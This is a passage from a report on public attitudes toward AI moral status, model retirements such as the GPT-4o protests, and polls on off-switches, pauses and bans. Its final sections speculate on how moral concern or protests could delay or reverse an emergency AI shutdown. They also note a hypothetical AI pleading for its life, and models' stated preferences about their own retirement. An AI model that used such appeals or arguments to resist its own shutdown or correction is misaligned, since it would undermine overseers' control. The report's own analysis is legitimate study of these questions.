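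The comparison also leaves out many uneventful changes, because Do and colleagues included a disruption only if users lost access altogether or there was a documented negative reaction. They measured the mood of communities, so a rise in distress could mean that existing members felt worse or that unhappy people posted more.

### Grief and the claim that the AI was wronged

The plea in the title of Lai's study, not to "kill the only model that still feels human", could express concern for GPT-4o or for the people who would miss it. Mourning alone doesn't show which, but some users seem to see the AI as a victim. One person in the collection that Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied wrote, "I am literally watching as they tear my companion apart piece by piece!" A #keep4o user defended the replacement, asking others not to hate GPT-5 because OpenAI's greed was "not its fault".

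Wu comes closest to counting such claims. Of the posts that made a demand, 3,371 (12%) fell into a category called "Rights and Welfare", or about 6% of all the posts Wu could classify. The category covers the rights and welfare of humans and users as well as AIs, so the share calling for better treatment of AIs was probably smaller. These percentages are only rough upper limits, because a post objecting to changes in GPT-4o's behaviour for the model's own sake might have been placed in another category.

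Grief and attachment were more common. In Wu's collection, 8,403 posts (about 15% of those classified) gave trust or a continuing relationship as a reason to keep GPT-4o. Lai searched the August 2025 posts for words expressing grief, attachment or betrayal and found them in about 14%. Lai did not count claims that OpenAI had wronged the model.

The two concerns often appeared together. In the "Rights and Welfare" category, 41% of posts also gave trust or the relationship as a reason. Attachment may lead people to think that an AI deserves better treatment, or people who already believe this may be more willing to become attached.

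These percentages can't be generalized to all chatbot users, because people who post under a campaign hashtag are a self-selected minority who probably care more than most about the model and its treatment. On the other hand, some users may keep such views to themselves for fear of ridicule. About 13% of the posts that made demands objected to people dismissing GPT-4o's users as addicted, deluded or similar.

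### How companies responded

Protests led companies to reverse changes for some users, at least for a while. Replika's owner, Luka, restored erotic roleplay on 24 March 2023 for people who had signed up before February. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 and later acknowledged that some users had needed more time and preferred the model's conversational style. In November 2025, an OpenAI employee wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and added, "I hope it dies soon". OpenAI retired the model in 2026 with about two weeks' notice, despite protests.

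Most companies on the list compiled by Do and colleagues did little to prepare their users. In 20 of the 30 disruptions they did not give users adequate information beforehand, and in 22 they offered no practical help. Among the exceptions, Inflection let users of its chatbot Pi export their conversations, and the maker of Moxie, a robot for children, released software intended to keep the robot's basic functions working after the company shut down.

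These measures were all for users, but Anthropic also cited the possible interests of the AI when it announced its commitments on 4 November 2025. Its promise to keep models' weights also covers models it uses heavily in-house. It said it would interview each model before retirement and record any preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were generally neutral about its retirement and included a request for more support for users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic then published a page of advice for these users.

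The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised Anthropic's commitments as first steps that went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Anthropic later went further by keeping Claude Opus 3 available after its retirement and giving it a newsletter when it expressed a wish to share its reflections. The company acknowledged that the context of an interview can bias a model's answers, and it did not commit to doing the same for other models.

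On its *Model deprecations* page for software developers, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. The page lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as retired on 30 November 2026 and Claude Opus 4.5 as scheduled for retirement on 22 January 2027. The company repeats its commitment to preserving weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point". That might not be enough for someone attached to a particular companion, because the commitment doesn't cover the saved conversations and character notes that made the companion distinct.

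## Who objects: age, sex, politics, religion, country and expertise

People on the political left and people who often use AI show somewhat more concern for AIs than others. The results for sex and age depend on what researchers ask. Most of these differences are small, and they come from questions about rights, welfare and cruelty, not about pausing or deleting an AI.

### Sex and age

Women and older participants were more reluctant than others to hurt the chatbot for money in the AI Harm Game, according to *Moral Concern for AI*.

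Surveys support this only in part. Dreksler and colleagues found that women were keener than men to protect animals and the environment for their own sake, but reported no such difference for AIs with subjective experience. The women in the game may have been reacting to a vivid display of pain, which the survey did not include.

Older people were less generous to AIs in the surveys than in the game. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, older members of the public were less likely to think that an AI with subjective experience should have computing rights or the freedom to act on its own. They were also less likely to want it held accountable, so they may find it harder to think of an AI as like a person. These results are tentative because the researchers tested five personal characteristics against nine protections, rights and duties without correcting for the number of tests. About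 two of the 45 results for the public would be statistically significant by chance.

The AIMS survey gives a similar result on age. Pauketat and colleagues compared two samples from 2024 and estimated how much the age difference between them contributed to the gap in concern about how people treat sentient AIs. Their estimate implies that younger respondents were slightly more concerned. A person can refuse to hurt a chatbot for money and also refuse to give it rights without contradiction. A small bonus may also tempt older people less because they tend to have more money.

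Women and older people were also more likely to support limits on AI development. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analyses answers from 1,098 US adults in the 2023 AIMS supplement, a separate survey focused on risk. On a scale from 1 to 7, women supported banning advanced AI about half a point more than otherwise similar men did. The link with age was weaker, at 0.1 to 0.2 points per standard deviation.

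In Britain, however, the youngest adults are the most hostile. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports a YouGov survey in which 55% of people aged 18 to 24 would get rid of generative AI if they could, compared with 42% of all adults. Only 27% of the youngest group would keep it. The British question was about tools people already use, while the American ones were mostly about systems smarter than humans, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

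### Hostility to AI and concern for an AI

People who want to be rid of generative AI are judging its effects on people. TechRadar suggests that young people may dislike it because of misinformation and the loss of entry-level jobs. Neither reason concerns whether deleting a chatbot would wrong it. A graduate who blames AI for her unemployment might still think it cruel to erase a conscious machine, while enthusiasts who use ChatGPT all day might regard it as a tool.

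In the 2021 AIMS survey, Pauketat and colleagues found no correlation between caution about developing sentient AI and moral consideration for it. But in the 2023 supplement, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) found that people who saw AI as more threatening tended to show less concern for how AIs are treated. They suggest that warnings about the dangers of AI could reduce sympathy for it, though they acknowledge that a correlation can't establish this.

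People can be hostile to AI and still sympathize with it, even if hostile people are less sympathetic on average. American women were more supportive of bans, and women were also more reluctant to hurt the chatbot in the game. The YouGov figure therefore can't show how young Britons would react if a company deleted an AI that seemed to have feelings.

### Politics and religion

Dreksler and colleagues found that people who placed themselves further to the right politically were less likely to support computing rights, legal protection or care for an AI with subjective experience, and less likely to want its welfare protected for its own sake. This pattern is less likely to be due to chance than the one for age, because it appeared on several questions and partly recurred among AI researchers. In the 2024 AIMS figures, liberals also appeared more concerned than conservatives about how people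 treat sentient AIs.

People on the right were more supportive of protecting the welfare of businesses. Some may see an AI as the property of the company that made it, which would give them a reason to let the company decide what happens to it, but the survey did not ask about this.

In the 2023 AIMS supplement, conservatives were slightly more supportive of banning advanced AI than liberals were. Support was about 0.2 points higher on the seven-point scale for each standard deviation toward the conservative end, which is roughly one step on a five-step scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative". This link was no longer significant after controlling for how much people trusted AI and its overseers and how risky they thought AI was. Political views had no significant link with support for slowing AI down.

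Politics, sex, age, race, income, education and exposure to AI together explained only 6% of the variation in support for bans and 8% in support for slowing development. Adding trust and perceived risk raised both figures to 46%, but this is to be expected because fear of AI and support for banning it are very similar attitudes.

The weak link with politics does not show that AI divides the parties less than other subjects do. To test that, researchers would need to ask the same people about an established partisan issue, such as gun control, and compare the gaps between parties.

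Religion seems to matter more for views on whether to build sentient AI than for views on how to treat it. More religious members of the public were more supportive of regulating and banning AI with subjective experience, but Dreksler and colleagues reported no link between their religiosity and the protections they would give it. Among AI researchers, the more religious were slightly less likely to think that such an AI deserved the same respect as people. One possible explanation is that they believe humans have a special status.

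### People who use AI often

Dreksler and colleagues, citing Colombatto and Fleming among others, suggest that people may attribute more subjective experience to AI as they use it more. In their own survey, frequent users of generative AI were more likely to say that an AI with subjective experience should have respect, care and legal protection. These users also saw such an AI as less dangerous and were more willing to let developers build it.

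But frequent users were also more likely to support protecting the welfare of businesses and of AIs *without* subjective experience. They may just like the technology, or agree more readily with statements about protecting things. Researchers who used AI more expected it to gain subjective experience sooner, but there was no such link among the public. The median forecast was 2043 among researchers who used AI more than once a day and 2055 among those who used it every few months.

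The AIMS data link exposure to AI with perceiving slightly more mind in it. The 2024 figures imply that the difference in exposure between the two samples corresponded to about 1.4 points on a 100-point scale of mind perception.

Attitudes may depend on the kind of exposure people have to AI. In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found that people who more often read or watched stories, news and other material about AI scored differently on five of six measures of moral consideration, but owning an AI or robotic device made no significant difference. Such material may shape attitudes, or people who already care about AIs may seek it out. Most devices that people owned in 2021 could not hold a fluent conversation, so the ownership result may not apply to today's chatbots.

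### Personality and wider beliefs

Players who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy, a trait that includes callousness and a lack of remorse, were more willing to harm the model in the AI Harm Game. Selfish players may just have wanted the bonus more. The psychopathy result is more informative because it suggests that the feelings that stop people from hurting each other also stopped some players from hurting a chatbot, even though they doubted that it could suffer.

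Pauketat and colleagues found that people who gave more moral consideration to animals and the environment tended to give more to sentient AIs. Being vegan was one of the strongest predictors, but that result probably rests on very few people. Only 0.5% of the representative sample in 2024 were vegan, and the same share of the 2021 sample would be about six respondents.

People who tended to see human qualities in technology, or who believed that artificial things can have spirits, showed more moral consideration for AIs. So did people with less prejudice against beings not made of carbon-based material, although that prejudice is already close to an attitude toward AI.

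### AI researchers and the public

Researchers and the public gave similar answers about most of the protections an AI with subjective experience should have, apart from computing rights. They differed more over what would count as evidence of experience and over whether anyone should build such an AI.

| Question | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance that AI will never have subjective experience | 25% | 10% |
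| Said AI would need subjective experience to match a skilled human as a therapist | 73% | 46% |
| Said the same about acting as a fair judge | 65% | 35% |
| How much intelligence contributes to deserving moral consideration (0 to 4) | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| How much perception and awareness contribute (0 to 4) | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Agreed that developers should never build AI with subjective experience | 41% | 17% |

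Most of the public thought an AI could not match a skilled human therapist without having experiences. If they came to believe a chatbot was that good, they would have to conclude that it had experiences or change their minds about what therapy requires. Researchers would face this choice less often. The public also gave intelligence more moral weight than researchers did, so a more capable AI might attract more public sympathy even without evidence that it could feel.

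Two thirds of the researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues said that an AI able to feel pain could one day exist. Their median estimate was a 0% chance that such an AI existed in 2024 and a 40% chance that one would exist by 2100. Asked a different question, 47% of the public said that AI would never have experiences such as pleasure or pain.

Expertise may not explain all these differences. The researchers included few women and some people outside the United States, while the public sample was American and balanced by sex. The researchers also were not necessarily the people who build the most advanced systems and might have to shut one down.

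### Differences between countries

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, runs online surveys called Global Dialogues in about 70 countries. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* says that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious. But the figure behind this, 36.3%, is the share who had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions *or* seemed conscious, which is a much weaker claim. Agnew, CIP's research director, lists things that had given participants this impression, including that "the AI was able to give the feedback I expected", which a person could also say about software they don't think is conscious.

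Agnew found a sharp cultural divide over whether AI is conscious. Respondents in Arabic-speaking regions rejected the idea, while those in southern Europe were more open to it. She suggests that culture or religion may influence scepticism. But only 1,023 people answered the question, about 15 per country on average, so the survey can at best support comparisons between large regions.

CIP describes its sample as globally representative, but its participants seem unusually familiar with AI. Two thirds used it for emotional support at least once a month. In the AIMS survey's representative American sample from late 2024, 48% had had none of the listed experiences with AI, such as having a conversation with an AI. Some of that difference may reflect the growth of AI use in 2025.

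In Global Dialogues, 58.3% of participants said that spontaneous questions suggesting curiosity would convince them at least somewhat that an AI was conscious. Learning over time would convince 54.3%, but statements of empathy would convince only 36.5%. In the American conjoint experiment, however, expressing emotions was among the features that most increased how wrong people thought it was to harm an AI. The difference could be due to the participants' nationalities or to the different questions, since people may want to protect an AI that expresses emotions without being convinced that it is conscious.

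Evidence on AI rights is even harder to compare between countries. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, a literature review, covers five papers on whether people think artificial entities might deserve moral consideration in future. Agreement ranged from 9.4% to 70%. The surveys differed in wording as well as country, and some used samples of students or members of the World Transhumanist Association, a group enthusiastic about using technology to transform human life. The range therefore shows little about which countries are more sympathetic to AIs.

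### Paid volunteers and representative samples

Many experiments on attitudes to AI recruit paid volunteers through Prolific. To see whether this matters, Pauketat and colleagues gave the 2024 AIMS survey to Prolific users and to a sample matched more closely to the census. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions, even though the Prolific users were recruited through the platform's "Representative Sample" option.

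| Measure | Census-matched sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mind perceived in existing AIs (0 to 100) | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| Concern about how people treat sentient AIs (1 to 7) | 3.98 | 3.79 |
| Support for sentient AIs and willingness to act for them (1 to 7) | 3.81 | 3.58 |
| Perceived threat from AI (1 to 7) | 4.72 | 4.47 |
| Support for a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Had had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
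| Not religious | 22% | 36% |

The Prolific group was less concerned for AIs and less afraid of them. Researchers can't easily correct for this difference by adjusting for participants' characteristics. The Prolific participants were more liberal and more exposed to AI, and both traits went with greater concern about how people treat AIs. Based on all the characteristics in the analysis, they should have scored about 0.2 points higher than the other sample on that measure, but they scored 0.2 points lower.

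The census-matched sample may not be the more accurate one. Its members scored higher on mind perception, concern, activism, caution and threat, as would happen if they were more inclined to agree with any survey statement. They were also more likely to say that sentient AIs already exist, and careless answers can inflate the measured share of people who hold an unusual belief. Pauketat and colleagues did not establish what caused the gap.

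If the census-matched respondents answered sincerely, surveys that recruited through Prolific, including the public half of the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, probably understate how much Americans care about AIs. The gap of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale is modest, but describing the fictional assistant Corion as sentient raised moral consideration by only about 0.3 points.

Comparisons within an experiment are safer, because both groups of participants come from the same website. Even if everyone on Prolific starts out slightly less sympathetic, researchers can still measure how much feelings matter by comparing responses to a story in which the AI has feelings with responses to one in which it doesn't. But the result could mislead if details like the AI's feelings affect experienced AI users differently from the half of Americans who had barely encountered AI.

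## Public support for off-switches, pauses and bans

When pollsters ask about human safety and control, about eight in ten Americans want people to be able to switch powerful AI off, and most want companies to slow its development. Far fewer want development to stop. The figures depend a good deal on the answer options, and pollsters rarely mention anything respondents would have to give up.

### The power to switch AI off

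The most direct figure comes from the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February 2026. Of these, 83% agreed that powerful AI systems must have mechanisms that let human operators shut them down promptly, and 85% agreed that people should have the right and the ability to limit or overrule what AI systems do.

The institute campaigns for such rules. The poll tested the principles of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a statement that visitors to its website can endorse, and the institute published the results on that site. A campaigning sponsor can still run an honest poll, but its choice of wording can affect the results. Agreement ranged only from 69% to 85% across the statements, including those on off-switches, labels on AI-generated content and companies' legal liability, so some respondents may have been approving of AI rules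 in general without thinking much about each one.

The institute also asked people to choose between opposing statements, which is a better test because nobody can agree with both. In one pair, 77% chose the statement that AI must stay under human control, with people able to stop systems when needed, and 11% chose the one that favored giving AI more independence for the sake of speed and scale. A habit of agreeing therefore can't explain most of the support. However, the first statement also said that people should decide what to delegate to AI, so some respondents may have chosen it for that reason.

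Seventy-six percent agreed with an even broader statement, that AI systems must not be designed to replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Hardly anyone wants AI to control such weapons, so this result is weak evidence of what people think about resistance to shutdown.

The institute gives a margin of error of 4.7 points, which is large for a poll of this size and about what a simple random sample of 435 people would have. The institute weighted respondents partly by how well they did on attention checks, such as questions about fictional politicians, and uneven weights reduce precision. A large majority would still favour an off-switch if the result were off by 4.7 points.

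A poll with no campaigning sponsor found similar views. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. The centre interviewed them on 24–28 September 2026, using a panel that NORC recruits by random selection rather than by taking volunteers. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, so respondents were not calling everything important.

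People can want an AI to have an off-switch without wanting anyone to use it. The institute's statement also did not specify what happens to the AI after the shutdown, so someone who would object to deleting a model could still agree with the statement, assuming that the operators would keep the weights and could restart the system.

### Slowing down or stopping development

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey of US adults from 17–23 February 2026. AP-NORC and Fox News also ran polls, but Fox News asked registered voters about the use of AI, not its development.

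| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, reported by Labow and Fortune | 64% | 27% | 8% | not reported |
| Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Fox News | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | not reported |

The share who said "too fast" is nearly the same in all three. The other answers differ more, probably because Pew reported "not sure" as a separate answer. If so, many of the people who call the pace about right, or too slow, don't hold that opinion firmly. (The Pew and AP-NORC polls were seven months apart, so some opinions may also have changed.)

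The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September, offered respondents four options for what US companies should do. Asked which came closest to their view, 30% chose stopping development of powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or did not answer.

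CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most of its respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, so many evidently hold that fear without wanting development to stop.

The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe, about twice the 30% who chose to stop in the Quinnipiac poll a year later, although public concern about AI had persisted.

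The most likely explanation for the gap is that Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to slow down instead. In total, 77% of them chose either stopping or slowing down, so the two results are compatible if many of those who want to slow down would also accept a pause when asked about it separately. In that case, the 30% is a better estimate of how many people think stopping is the best policy, and the two-thirds of how many would accept it.

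People who want to slow or stop AI also fear different things. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Many supporters of a halt may therefore be thinking of criminals, companies or armies, and may have no opinion about how to deal with a system that resists being switched off.

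### Removing or prohibiting AI

Stopping development would leave today's chatbots running, whereas the British YouGov question mentioned earlier was about getting rid of generative AI entirely. In that poll, 42% would get rid of it and, according to TechRadar, 22% were undecided, which leaves about 36% who would keep it. This is the only result here that involves removing systems people already use. Support fell short of a majority, although young adults were more willing.

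Nobody can make generative AI vanish, so the question was hypothetical and respondents could express annoyance without giving anything up. It also covered the whole technology rather than a single product. TechRadar reports that answers to a separate YouGov question about ChatGPT were largely positive, with above-average trust. People may associate "generative AI" with fake videos and lost jobs but think of ChatGPT as a handy tool. A government that shut down a particular chatbot could therefore meet more opposition than the 42% suggests.

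Some people might also want a technology taken away from everyone even though they would not give it up alone. A student who uses a chatbot because all her classmates do could be glad if everyone lost access, but angry if only she did. This could help explain why the youngest adults were the keenest to get rid of generative AI, even though other research suggests they are among its most active users.

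Americans are more willing to prohibit AI that doesn't exist yet. In the AIMS questionnaire for 2023, Pauketat and colleagues asked for agreement with statements supporting these bans, among others:

- a global ban on developing sentient robots or AIs
- a ban on developing artificial general intelligence smarter than humans
- a global ban on data centres big enough to train smarter-than-human AI

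Anthis and colleagues report that, among respondents with an opinion in 2023, 69% supported banning sentient AI and 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans. Those answers are three years old, but 66% still supported a ban on sentient AI in the census-matched sample from late 2024.

In February 2026, 69% of voters in the Future of Life Institute poll agreed that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should be prohibited, and 9% disagreed. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Even people who want superintelligence built one day could agree with this statement, whereas the AIMS statements had no such condition.

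Pauketat and colleagues interpret their results as support for slowing development without stopping it. That seems right if respondents saw the bans as limits on a few dangerous kinds of AI. These bans may attract more support than getting rid of generative AI because the public wouldn't notice the loss of something nobody has built, although the two questions were also asked in different countries.

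### How wording changes the answers

People tend to agree with statements put to them, so a survey question that offers only a statement in favour of a rule will usually overestimate support for it. Researchers can guard against this by also including the opposite statement. Pauketat and colleagues asked people whether they supported government regulation that slows down AI development and, separately, whether they opposed it. Anyone who agreed with both was either not paying attention or agreeing out of habit. The Future of Life Institute reported responses only to a statement in favour of an off-switch.

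The same AIMS questionnaire described a six-month pause in AI development in two ways. In one version, technology leaders were calling for it because of "profound risks to society and humanity". In the other, critics argued that AI research could "create enormous social and economic benefits". A poll that gives only one side's argument can't show how much support depends on that argument.

Small changes in how a question describes a danger can affect the answers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April, and only 45% were concerned that AI might bring about "the end of the human race". AI could threaten human survival without ending the human race, and 18% of YouGov's respondents said they were not sure. News may also have raised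 concern in the Quinnipiac poll, which followed public warnings about rogue AI agents.

#### A stated cost

Pollsters sometimes mention a drawback to see whether people still support a measure. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this. In a May 2025 poll reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to move quickly, even if that led to mistakes.

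These trade-offs are fairly easy to accept. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so they may see slower development as another benefit of safety standards. A delayed breakthrough is a real loss, but respondents did not have to imagine a specific one, such as a medicine arriving five years late. The Axios figures also add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents had to pick a side, and "get it right the first time" is hard to reject.

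#### A named rival

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters favoured careful AI development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The question thus included a common argument for fast development, that a slowdown would let China take the lead. President Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown for this reason, according to Fortune.

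The two in ten who chose speed are close to the 23% in the Axios poll, which mentioned breakthroughs instead of a rival. Mentioning China therefore doesn't seem to have persuaded many people. The comparison is rough, because the polls differed in date, population and wording, and the word "careful" appeals to people whatever the alternative. A fairer test would randomly split one sample in half and ask both halves the same question, mentioning China to only one.

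Two of the three AIMS statements avoid the problem by specifying a *global* ban, under which no rival could get ahead. Someone could support a global ban but oppose one that applied only to American companies. Quinnipiac's options concerned only companies in the United States. The 30% who chose stopping may therefore include people who would accept some risk of falling behind, but Quinnipiac did not remind them of that risk.

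#### Who does the stopping

The polls also differ in who would have the power to stop AI. In the off-switch statement, "human operators" would have it, and they would often be employees of the company that runs the system. In the Quinnipiac question on pace, the companies would stop themselves, yet 74% of that poll's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Many voters don't trust government to handle AI either. In one Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. When Fox News asked in its December poll who should oversee AI, voters split between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), and only 11% chose the president. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither main party to do a good job of handling AI.

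People who agree that somebody should be able to stop AI may therefore disagree about who should have that power. A voter who wants an off-switch might still object if the president ordered a company to use it, or if a company that had lost public trust decided to use it on its own.

### Human-like language and losing control

News stories often describe AI systems as thinking, deciding or wanting things. Critics worry that this language misleads readers about the technology. It could plausibly also make readers more afraid that AI will escape human control.

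*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 815 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read about large language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest products or videos.

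For each topic, the researchers prepared two versions with the same content. They wrote that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version, and "the mechanisms behind them" in the plainer one. Among other questions on loss of control, they asked participants whether they agreed that people might be unable to switch AI off once it became advanced enough.

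To measure the evidence, the researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₀₁ = P(data | no effect) / P(data | an effect)

A value of 5, for example, means that the data are five times as likely if the language makes no difference as they are if it does. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence either way.

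Hou and colleagues found evidence favouring no effect of human-like wording on views about loss of control, both when they combined the two subjects and when they looked at recommendation systems alone. The result for language models alone, which matter more here, was inconclusive. The experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt that human-like wording frightens readers in a single sitting, but it doesn't settle the question for chatbots.

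Another 97 participants read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. They then saw AI's effect on society as much less positive (the data were about 147,000 times as likely if their views had changed as if they had not) and had less confidence in safety testing. But even in this group, the result for loss of control was inconclusive.

This may be partly due to the design. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions about loss of control before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. This matters little when comparing human-like and plain language, because both groups answered the same questions. But the group that read the warnings had no such comparison, so if the later statements were harder to agree with, they could have hidden a real change in its views.

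The human-like wording was also mild. It described systems that think and make decisions, but didn't mention suffering or fear of death. Participants also judged whether humans could turn off advanced AI, not whether they should. If the wording made them more reluctant to turn AI off but no more worried about losing control, this experiment would not have detected it.

### Lost services and conscious machines

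None of the questions described here asked people whether they would accept losing AI services they use. An off-switch doesn't affect the public until someone uses it, but a shutdown could interrupt people's work, studies or nightly conversations with an AI companion. The protests over GPT-4o show how strongly some users react to losing even one model.

Some people would lose much more than others in a shutdown. In the YouGov survey, 18% of Americans used AI tools at least daily, while 43% used them less than once a month or never. Much of the public could therefore support a shutdown without expecting to miss anything, though they might find that their bank or hospital relied on AI more than they had realised. A majority could support a shutdown in a poll while a minority fiercely opposed it.

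When pollsters asked about off-switches and pauses, they also did not ask people to suppose that the AI was conscious. YouGov came closest with a separate question about whether conscious AI systems should have "any legal rights or protections". 14% said yes, 55% said no and 30% were not sure. The people who said no would presumably not object to an off-switch for the AI's sake.

YouGov's 14% is surprisingly low compared with the 38% who supported legal rights for sentient AI in earlier surveys. YouGov asked about consciousness, whereas the AIMS surveys asked about sentience, which may sound more like an ability to suffer. YouGov also included undecided respondents in its percentages, unlike the AIMS surveys, but leaving them out raises support only to about 20%, so this explains only part of the gap.

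People who said no may also have been thinking of lawsuits and voting rather than protection from deletion. Conversely, someone who wants the law to protect a conscious AI from cruelty can still support an off-switch.

Many people may also distrust an AI that claims to be conscious. In the Future of Life Institute poll, 78% agreed that AI should identify itself as artificial and not claim experiences it does not have. If a system pleaded for its life during a shutdown, some of these respondents might think it was breaking that rule and see this as another reason to switch it off. Others might wonder whether the experiences were real, and the poll statement does not cover what operators should do in that case.

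## How moral attitudes could help or hinder an emergency shutdown

Public opinion can influence whether anyone orders an emergency shutdown of an AI system and how long the system stays off, but it can't stop an engineer from switching the system off immediately. Polls, experiments and the GPT-4o protests provide evidence about parts of this process. The rest is conjecture, because none of this evidence comes from an actual emergency shutdown.

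### Who decides and who can delay

A company can shut down its own models, but some legislators in the United States also want the government to be able to order a shutdown. Two members of Congress, one from each main party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

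In late November, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reviewed three federal and Californian proposals for emergency powers, none of which had become law. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. This vagueness could give public opinion more influence, because an official who can't point to a clear legal test has to defend the decision personally and so has more reason to worry about how people will react.

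Several other groups could then delay the shutdown or bring it to an early end.

| Step | How opinion could affect it | What this rests on |
|---|---|---|
| An official or executive orders the stop | They expect a backlash and wait | Conjecture |
| Staff carry out the order | Some think it wrongs the AI, and stall or refuse | Experiments with robots, in which few people refused an order |
| A court reviews the order | The company, its customers or the AI's defenders ask a judge to suspend it | Conjecture |
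| Users react | They protest or move to another service | Posts about GPT-4o and companion apps |
| Legislators decide whether it lasts | They respond to voters and businesses | Polls about controlling AI, but none about a long shutdown |

### A stop of hours and a stop of months

In the first few hours, most people would not know that anything had happened, so public opinion would matter mainly through the reaction decision-makers expected. An executive who remembered how quickly OpenAI brought back GPT-4o might wait for better evidence of danger. Another, who had read that about eight in ten Americans want powerful AI to have an off-switch, might expect public support. Either could be wrong, and none of the surveys measured what reaction officials or executives would expect.

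Staff would probably obey an order to shut down an AI. In the robot experiments, people usually hesitated for seconds, a delay that would rarely matter, and nobody refused a direct order to erase the iCat. But those participants had known the robot for eight minutes, whereas an engineer may have worked on a model for years. AI researchers also take the possibility of machine experience more seriously than the public does. Even so, one engineer's reluctance would matter only if nobody else could carry out the shutdown.

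A shutdown that lasts for months becomes a political matter, as businesses lose money, companies go to court, elections are held and the original danger may start to seem remote. The moral question can change too. An AI loses little from a day's pause, but Goldstein and Lederman argued, in discussing paused conversations, that a pause nobody ends is no longer like sleep. People who accepted the shutdown in its first week could therefore object in its sixth month without having changed their principles.

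Users' distress might fade over the same period, as the extra loneliness did in the communities that Do and colleagues studied. If it did, fewer people would still be campaigning after six months than at the start, and those who remained would be more committed.

### How a small group could outweigh a majority

Politicians have reason to care about how strongly voters feel as well as how many agree. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60,000 of a district's 100,000 voters want a dangerous AI to stay off, 5,000 think that keeping it off wrongs the AI, and 35,000 have no opinion. Only 1% of the first group would change their vote over the issue, compared with 30% of the second.

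- Votes gained by keeping the AI off: 60,000 × 0.01 = 600
- Votes lost by keeping it off: 5,000 × 0.30 = 1,500

The local legislator would lose 900 votes overall by siding with the majority, even though the majority is 12 times as large as the minority. The minority prevails whenever its members are more than 12 times as likely to change their vote.

The result depends heavily on how frightened the majority is. If the danger were vivid enough for 3% of the larger group to change their vote, the legislator would gain 1,800 votes and lose 1,500 by keeping the AI off, a net gain of 300. Nobody has measured either percentage for a real shutdown.

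The #keep4o protests show that a small group can have an effect, since OpenAI gave in within days. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to please paying customers, which a government facing an emergency would not have. OpenAI also retired the model six months later anyway. Most of the protesters were defending something they valued, and people who campaign for their own sake may accept a good replacement. In the AIMS survey, the Americans who condemned torturing sentient AIs were not very willing to demonstrate about it, which suggests that the committed group was small in 2021.

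### Caviola's prediction of a divided society

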